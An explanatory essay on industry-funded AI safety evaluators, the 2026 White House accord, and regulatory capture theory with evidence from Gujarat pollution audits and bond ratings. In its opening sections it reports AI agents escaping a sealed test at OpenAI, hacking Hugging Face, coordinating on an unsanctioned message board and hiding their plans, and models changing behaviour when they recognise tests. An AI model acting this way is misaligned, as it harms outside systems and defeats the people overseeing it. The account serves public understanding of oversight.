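# Industry-funded AI safety bodies: regulatory capture, expertise and democratic legitimacy

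## Who checks AI companies, and who pays the checkers?

An industry-funded AI safety body tests, audits or sets safety standards for AI companies that pay for it, directly or through a common fund. It is one kind of third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or checks its safety practices, whoever pays. The most relevant companies here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Few people had heard of their outside reviewers until the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. By the end of September, the heads of the largest companies had promised at the White House to work with outside auditors.

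People often confuse two questions about industry-funded AI safety bodies. The first, an empirical question, is whether depending on the companies distorts what reviewers find and say. The second is whether technical experts can decide for the public how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. This second question would remain even if every reviewer were honest. Both are easier to discuss once it is clear what the reviewers do and who funds them.

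### Testing, auditing, setting standards and deciding

Researchers test a model by giving it questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for instance, while others test for bad behaviour such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. The developer then decides how to respond, and may make the model refuse certain requests from the general public or postpone the release. The model is tested again after the fix.

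Evaluators' results are less conclusive than the word "test" suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in settings the testers did not try. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thinks the evidence is fairly strong that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. An evaluator's report therefore combines measurement with interpretation, which gives the public some reason to care who the evaluator is.

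An audit checks a company's practices against criteria such as its own stated policy, a published standard or a law. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent evaluation nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to describe that work as an audit. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. They also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally committed to considering their findings when deciding whether to deploy. An auditor can therefore be defined as someone who has enough access, has a right or duty to report, and reports to someone whose decision the report can affect.

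Setting a standard means deciding in advance what counts as a good test or a safe practice. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is so far only a plan, but several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for their own working conditions. Under AEF-1, they disclose how an evaluation went and what conflicts of interest they had. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, used it to disclose its work on OpenAI's Astra model. The standard puts the time that an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four, NPR reported. The disclosure lets readers see the shortfall, but AEF-1 could not secure more time because OpenAI had never committed to providing it.

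The developer also decides whether to release a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the case of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. OpenAI did not need the institute's agreement to release the model, and the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

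### The evaluators in late 2026

METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, at the end of 2023. It received its first large grant in 2024, from a philanthropic funding initiative. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the grant at about $17 million, out of some $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 contributions, but the increase is still large. METR remains small, with fewer than fifty full-time staff.

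None of METR's funding comes from the companies. METR lists foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder Beth Barnes, describes an earlier, looser rule, which let the companies' staff donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of the total.

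The companies do give METR two things it could not easily buy elsewhere: access to models that the public cannot use, and a large free allowance of tokens, the units of text in which companies meter the use of their models. METR has disclosed, in a report that NPR quoted, that these "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". This is access dependence, an evaluator's reliance on a company's permission to see its models, staff and records. A no-payment rule does not reduce this dependence, because it exists whether or not the company pays.

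In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was supposed to be keeping in a sealed environment hacked Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents coordinated the hack, which lasted several days, on a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI for the work, which Redwood Research says is its standard policy.

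OpenAI nevertheless set the terms. The three spent a total of six days on the premises and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of the report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). By then, the agents had been hacking into various systems for two months, The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Redwood Research also says the agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also redact material, although the researchers stated that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

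The Indian Express called METR's 91-page report the most comprehensive account so far, with alarming new details about how the agents tried to keep their plans secret. Those details count against the suspicion that METR went easy on OpenAI. But however honest the researchers were, readers could not learn from the report whether OpenAI had been careless, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

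Other evaluators differ from METR in what they check and how they are funded. Apollo Research, based in the United Kingdom, tests models for companies before release, and in 2025 it examined a pre-release snapshot of an Anthropic model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside testers reached the model through Anthropic's programming interface, under settings that prevented the company from storing the content. The testers then gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings to reproduce. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Mint for *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that, without hard constraints, companies can easily talk themselves into cutting safety work short to stay in the race.

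Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own industry group. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on audits. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Its founding framework, with 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance that an audit might give, and its central claim is that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI also endorsed an Illinois law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. That requirement does not begin until January 2028.

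Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that show how well models perform work in particular industries. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly thirty during the year and raised $40 million in August. Investors expect a return, and a for-profit evaluator has to earn it from customers, so the obvious question for any such firm is whether those customers include the companies whose models it ranks. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that fees are only one way an assessor can become dependent on a company. The assessor may also rely on it for repeat contracts, hold shares in it, or hope for a job there later.

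### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, third parties who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Within days Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

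Anthropic pays for this work directly. In a blog post quoted by CNBC, it conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR found that Accenture already has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's tools by large firms, and that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. The arrangement may let Faculty's staff see far more than an evaluator who gets four days with a model, but it also makes their employer more financially dependent on Anthropic, which is both a business partner and the funder of the evaluations.

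Evaluators can get access to a company without being paid by it, though. METR and other nonprofits have discussed with Anthropic piloting parts of embedded evaluation with the nonprofits' own money. Something similar has already happened at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal system for catching misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published an account in its *Updates* in October. In the same weeks as a dispute over its dismissal of staff who had dealt with evaluators, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

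### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq sets out its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they turn up.
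3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of both and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise and sets up no government certificate. It also leaves open who counts as independent, what method an auditor should use, and whether anyone outside the company will read the result.

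The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards some of this as a strength. It argues that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual troubles of government licensing, and that a public promise may give the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, grounds to punish a company that breaks it. The argument about public promises has some weight, although the institute concedes that nobody knows which agency would judge whether a control is "robust". Letting companies choose their auditors is harder to accept as a pure gain, because they can also switch to a different one the next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

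On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for some of the steps. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). Because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, a company can meet both deadlines and still have an auditor who starts work with no agreed minimum to audit against.

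### Four things to ask of any arrangement

An arrangement for checking an AI company may be independent in one respect and not in another. It helps to ask separately who pays, who chooses the reviewer, who has editorial control (the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published), and who decides whether to release the AI system.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who controls publication? | Who decides on release? |
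|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own testing | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR's donors; companies give free tokens | METR, with companies that agree to take part | METR; companies approve any use of non-public evidence | The company |
| The Hugging Face investigation | The evaluators, with no fee from OpenAI | OpenAI, which invited them in | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
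| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rule | Anthropic |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company, in the ordinary case | The company | No rule in the accord | The company |

The Frontier Risk Report, METR's study of what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them, differs most from the table's first row. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. By METR's account, the companies could veto the disclosure of particular non-public evidence but had no editorial control. They could also have declined to take part. The last column is the same in every row. California has recently passed laws on private verification bodies, and other designs would change some of the table's entries, but for now an outside reviewer can at most inform the company's choice or embarrass it afterwards.

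The first three columns bear on whether reviewers can stay honest. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, lastingly diverts an oversight body from the public interest towards the industry's interest. A fee or a company's power to refuse access can make capture possible, but showing that capture has happened takes separate evidence that the oversight itself has changed in this way.

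The last column raises the other question, about expertise and legitimacy. Expertise is the knowledge and skill that let someone answer questions in a field more reliably than people who lack them. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, and a person can have a great deal of expertise without having that right.

Suppose a reviewer takes no fee, wants no job at the company and has seen all the relevant evidence. She tests a new model and correctly reports that releasing it would raise a hospital network's annual chance of a crippling cyberattack from 1% to 2%, but would also help chemists find useful drugs sooner. She is neither captured nor mistaken, yet her tests do not show whether the drugs are worth the added risk, or whether the hospital's patients should bear it for the benefit of people elsewhere. A patient could accept every number in her report and still ask what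 entitles her to choose for him. He could ask the same of the company, which currently makes that decision.

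## What is regulatory capture, and how could anyone prove it?

Scholars first developed the theory of capture to explain American public agencies that could license companies, set their prices and forbid some of their practices. The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), described a life cycle that such agencies tend to follow. Years of public anger at an industry lead to a law and a new commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. Then the public loses interest, politicians stop defending the commission, and mostly industry people still come to its hearings. In middle age the commission mainly tries to avoid trouble with the industry. In old age it protects the industry, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

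Bernstein did not explain why the public's attention fades so much faster than the industry's. The economist George Stigler gave an answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 each and gives five firms $200 million each, so the public loses $1 billion and the firms gain $1 billion. Each firm would profit from spending anything less than $200 million to secure the rule. A citizen who spends an afternoon reading the draft has already lost more than the $10 at stake, and her letter will almost certainly change nothing. If every citizen gave a dollar, they would have $100 million to oppose the rule. But people who gave nothing would benefit just as much from its defeat,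 so each of them does best to keep the dollar and hope that others give. Five firms can organise much more easily. They might win even if the rule cost each citizen $30 and left society $2 billion worse off overall, because $30 is still too little for most people to fight over.

A good rule can fail for the same reason. A safety requirement that saved 100 million people $10 each and cost five firms $100 million each would have a net benefit of $500 million, yet each firm would have far more reason to fight it than any citizen would have to defend it. Stigler's logic suggests that the firms are likely to win, which in AI could mean too much regulation or too little, depending on what the companies want.

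Industries rarely get everything they want from regulators, though. Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), modelled a regulator who wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay higher prices. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from extra profit. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit has peaked, so a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly level. So a few visible benefits to the public don't show that an agency is free of industry influence.

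*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a regulatory agency that can hide what it knows. A legislature wants to limit a firm's profits but can't see the firm's costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that those costs are low. If it reports the proof, the legislature pays the firm less. The firm therefore gains from the agency's silence and can share some of that gain with the officials, perhaps by hiring them later.

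Suppose the officials' silence is worth $50 million to the firm, and the firm has to spend $2.50 to give them a benefit worth $1, because favours are less efficient than cash. It can then offer them a benefit worth at most $20 million. The legislature can prevent the deal by offering the officials at least that much for disclosure, or by changing the firm's contract so that less money depends on the secret. This model is the closest of these to AI evaluation. An evaluator doesn't set prices, but may know something about an AI model that the public doesn't, and a company could benefit greatly if a report left it out.

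### Capture without a bribe

An honest regulator can still end up serving the industry. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described one way this happens, which she called information capture. US agencies have to consider public comments on a draft rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignored an important one. Companies can submit unlimited technical material, all of it accurate, and officials must spend their time answering it. Smaller groups drop out because they can't afford to review it all. The agency then hears mostly from the companies and writes its rule accordingly.

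Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

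These figures are evidence against the idea that AI companies are overwhelming regulators with scholarship. They are a weaker test of Wagner's theory, in which the total amount of material wears down officials and small groups, because a long technical submission may contain few citations. Tran and colleagues point out that the companies also have other ways to reach officials, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

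In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described cultural capture among bank regulators. Officials may side with people they see as like themselves, defer to people of higher status, or find it hard to rule against people they know socially. An official influenced in this way sincerely believes that the industry is right, so her bank records would show no evidence of the influence.

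AI evaluation is a small field, and some of its leading figures, such as Miles Brundage of AVERI, previously worked at AI companies. This experience gives them useful knowledge of how a company works, but may also lead them to share some of its assumptions. An outsider can't tell from career history alone how far either is true.

### The evidential test

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for capture in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An industry has captured regulation only if it diverts regulation from the public interest on purpose, and does so consistently or repeatedly. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. They call it weak if industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off than it would be without any.

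An inspection regime might prevent 100 serious accidents a year if it worked as intended, while its burdens harm the public as much as 20 accidents would. If industry pressure reduces the number prevented to 60, the regime still does more good than harm, so capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the regime. If the number falls to 10, capture is strong, because the regime now does more harm than good. People who argue that a captured regulator should be abolished usually assume strong capture without showing it.

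Carpenter's test for capture has three parts:

1. State what the public interest required, in terms that someone could dispute with evidence.
2. Show that policy shifted away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and caused it.

A European example shows how much work it takes to prove capture. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to make clear that its planned AI Act would not cover open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that the final Act contains an open-source exemption. It looks suspicious that a company got what it asked for.

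But the exemption may not have been against the public interest, since the public also has an interest in AI innovation, and Google argued that open-source software was essential to it. The exemption was also narrower than Google wanted, because it leaves out high-risk systems and some others. The hardest thing to prove is that Google's request caused the exemption. Universities and volunteer programmers had their own reasons to want one, and the EU might have granted it if Google had never written. The request and the final text aren't enough to settle the matter, but successive drafts, minutes of meetings and interviews with the officials could help.

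Even when an agency responds to a public comment in writing, the comment may not have influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

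The first part of the test is also harder to apply to AI than to, say, electricity prices, because experts disagree about what AI regulation is for. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about fairness could therefore disagree about whether industry had diverted the same law from its purpose.

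### A private body with no public mandate

The law never gave a duty to METR, to Faculty at Anthropic, or to the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord, so they can't be diverted from one. Before anyone can say that the industry has captured such a body, they need to say what it was supposed to do.

One reasonable baseline for judging capture is the body's stated purpose, along with any promises the public relies on. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, the agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which was convenient for OpenAI. This shows that METR depended on OpenAI for access, but it doesn't yet show capture, because METR had never promised to answer that question, readers could find out about the limits, and one investigation can't establish a lasting change. The evidence for capture would be much stronger if METR repeatedly dropped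 subjects after companies objected and its early drafts showed that it had planned to cover them.

Suppose an industry sets up a safety body to reassure the public and change nothing. Calling the body "captured" is misleading, because it has worked for the industry from the start and never had any independence to lose. The industry may still use it to capture public policy, for instance by persuading legislators to drop a planned law because the body exists. Wei and colleagues treat private regulators as one of several intermediaries, along with universities and the press, through which companies can influence policymakers. On their account, capture has happened only if that influence produces a policy that harms the public interest.

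Government testing institutes are an intermediate case. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the original British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. It also reports criticism that their relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. A researcher could measure such an institute against its public purpose, but it makes no binding rules for industry to influence. The researcher would have to examine which tests it runs, how it words its findings and what it withholds. What it withholds is particularly hard to check. According to a press report that Yew and Judge quote, the UK institute often doesn't publish its results, citing security and intellectual property.

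A law can remove much of this difficulty by giving a private body a defined task, as Illinois has done with its compliance audits. Once the audits begin, anyone who suspects that the auditors have become too lenient can compare their work with the statute's purpose, if the published summaries are detailed enough.

### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

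Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees said that companies argued against regulation by invoking a race with China, and that they steered discussions towards technical details. One former congressional staff member compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows far more of them and can always produce new ones. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned the status of industry figures, including how being close to a "cool tech CEO" appeals to officials. None said that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak thought bank regulators had with finance.

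Most of the interviewees did not think that the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but they feared that it might. Most expected capture to result in weak rules or none. The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024, although the list may have prompted some of their answers. Few of the arrangements now in dispute existed at the time.

Two works from 2025 make theoretical arguments. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf drew on the economic theory to argue that AI safety regulation is at risk of capture. Confirming this prediction would take evidence about particular rules. Yew and Judge examined how safety techniques themselves can help companies avoid or influence regulation. They built on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that lets a company escape the reach of an existing law and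 efforts to change the law.

Their most relevant example is model evaluation. AI companies make voluntary if-then commitments to adopt certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they describe these tests as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies emphasise how young the science is. Amodei wrote in 2024, about the California bill SB 1047, that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund research to improve the science, and the research makes the voluntary system look more credible.

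The two claims are compatible, because a test could be good enough to inform a company's own judgement but too crude to support legal penalties. But a company that thinks its tests are too crude for a law should be equally modest about them when it reassures the public. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the techniques fail to protect anyone. They show that an argument is useful to the companies, but not whether it is true or changed any legislator's mind. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, but one of his stated objections, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, differed from Amodei's.

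*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to count cases. It sorts 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in a company), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The paper applies this taxonomy to 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a collection on a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports sampled from a search covering three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

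Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They identified 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and evasion of the law, which included breaches and contentious readings of privacy, copyright, labour and competition law. About half the articles also contained a narrative that the team thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12%).

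These counts depend on the coders' judgment and on which articles were chosen. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in just 3% of the Reuters sample. The team had also filtered Reuters headlines for words including "antitrust", which may help explain why breaches of the law appeared so often.

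The bigger problem is that the study defines mechanisms of capture too broadly. It includes ignoring copyright law, which may be seriously wrong but doesn't necessarily influence any regulator, and publicly complaining that rules are unfair, which it labels "playing victim". With categories this broad, 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one mechanism. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single news agency for most of their data and can't show that any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their method doesn't justify. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of places to look for capture, but researchers still need to apply the second and third parts of Carpenter's test to each case.

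### Do strict safety rules protect the largest companies?

Most of the experts Wei's team interviewed worried that AI companies would weaken regulation, but other critics worry that the largest companies want more of it. Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with them, has complained of a "cartel", and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, has warned that strict safety rules could benefit the large laboratories. Dickinson makes a similar argument about technology law in general. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and thinks courts applying long-standing general law would usually do better.

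The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Suppose every developer must buy an audit that costs $20 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. The large company might gladly pay if the rule kept start-ups out of its market. It might also ask the government to require whatever it already does. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such rules because they create new costs only for rivals. Agreements between developers to slow development raise a further concern, since competitors who agree to produce less are doing what cartels do, even if their reason is safety.

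There is less evidence that this is happening. Only three of the 17 interviews in that study touched on the use of AI policy against competitors. One interviewee thought that companies did not have this aim yet because they had not made AI a commercial success, which is no longer true. Another thought that rules could add little because billion-dollar training runs were already a barrier to competitors. That argument is still strong for frontier models but weaker for companies that build on them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is critical of centralised regulation, but it too says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for this kind of protection in recent decades.

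The details of a rule also matter. The Illinois audit law exempts companies below a revenue threshold, which spares start-ups the cost, so the law is a poor way to keep them out of the market. It might still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold.

If OpenAI or Anthropic supports a safety rule, that alone is weak evidence of capture. A company may support a rule because it expects an advantage, because it is worried about the danger, or both, and the rule may be good for the public in any of these cases. As Tran and colleagues note, Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's preferences doesn't establish capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he had shown that a regulator who is still learning about uncertain products, under pressure from patients, may approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. The early companies benefit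 even though none of them has influenced the regulator improperly.

Accusations of capture can serve an interest too. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes a tactic in which an industry warns of capture to oppose regulation. The tactic is clever because people who distrust large companies tend to worry most about capture, and they might otherwise have supported the rule. Cohere may be right about the large laboratories, but it also competes with them, so its complaint needs the same scrutiny as their support. A convincing case would need a specific requirement that burdens small developers without making anyone safer, and drafts or correspondence showing that a large company got it into the rule.

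## Does being paid by the inspected company change what the inspector finds?

An auditor who hopes to work for a company again has a reason to shade a bad report, meaning to make it kinder than the evidence supports. Shading pays when:

*drop in the chance of renewal × future fees > chance of being caught × penalty*

Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from an AI company, and an honest bad report would cut her chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Honesty would then cost her $4 million on average. If she softens the report, she runs a 5% risk of a $20 million penalty, which costs her $1 million on average, so softening it leaves her $3 million better off. Removing the temptation would require raising the chance of catching her to at least 20%, or the penalty to at least $80 million.

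If an outside body assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund, the company no longer decides who comes back. The 40-point drop in the chance of renewal disappears, so the left side falls to zero. If the outside body also strikes off auditors who shade, she would lose $10 million in future assigned work as well as the $20 million, which raises the penalty to $30 million. Assignment alone leaves the chance of being caught at 5%, so her expected cost from shading is $1.5 million, and the company could still tempt her with a larger bribe. If the body also re-checks her work and catches shading 25% of the time, the bribe has to exceed $7.5 million.

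The inequality describes a calculating auditor, but a company can also get lenient reports from honest ones. If ten honest auditors disagree about how strict to be, the company can hire the most lenient. She reports what she believes, but stricter auditors get less work, and the published reports end up more lenient than the profession's average opinion. Assigning auditors at random also prevents this.

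### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator on a two-year randomised experiment. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

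1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

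Near the end, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which the auditors did not expect. For particulates (dust and soot), the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

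Some auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

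The plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings at the 99th percentile reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

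The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the plants got them as a package. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomised comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on one another, since a plant could undo the effect of better pay with a bribe if nobody re-checked the audits, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for central payment alone.

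The old system had safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Koivula and Tlaie recommend similar rotation for AI assessors. Gujarat's experience gives some reason to doubt that rotation achieves much while the company still chooses the next auditor.

Two features of Gujarat helped the reforms to work, and AI evaluation often lacks both. A college could remeasure the same pollutant at the same chimney, whereas much of a report on an AI model is interpretation. The regulator also acted on bad results, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. An AI company can usually release its model whatever the evaluator writes, so a more honest report might change its behaviour less.

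### Bond ratings before and after the borrower paid

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A borrower with a better rating pays less interest. In 1970 Moody's, one of the two main American agencies, began charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

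While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same ones. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues calculate saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a higher rating.

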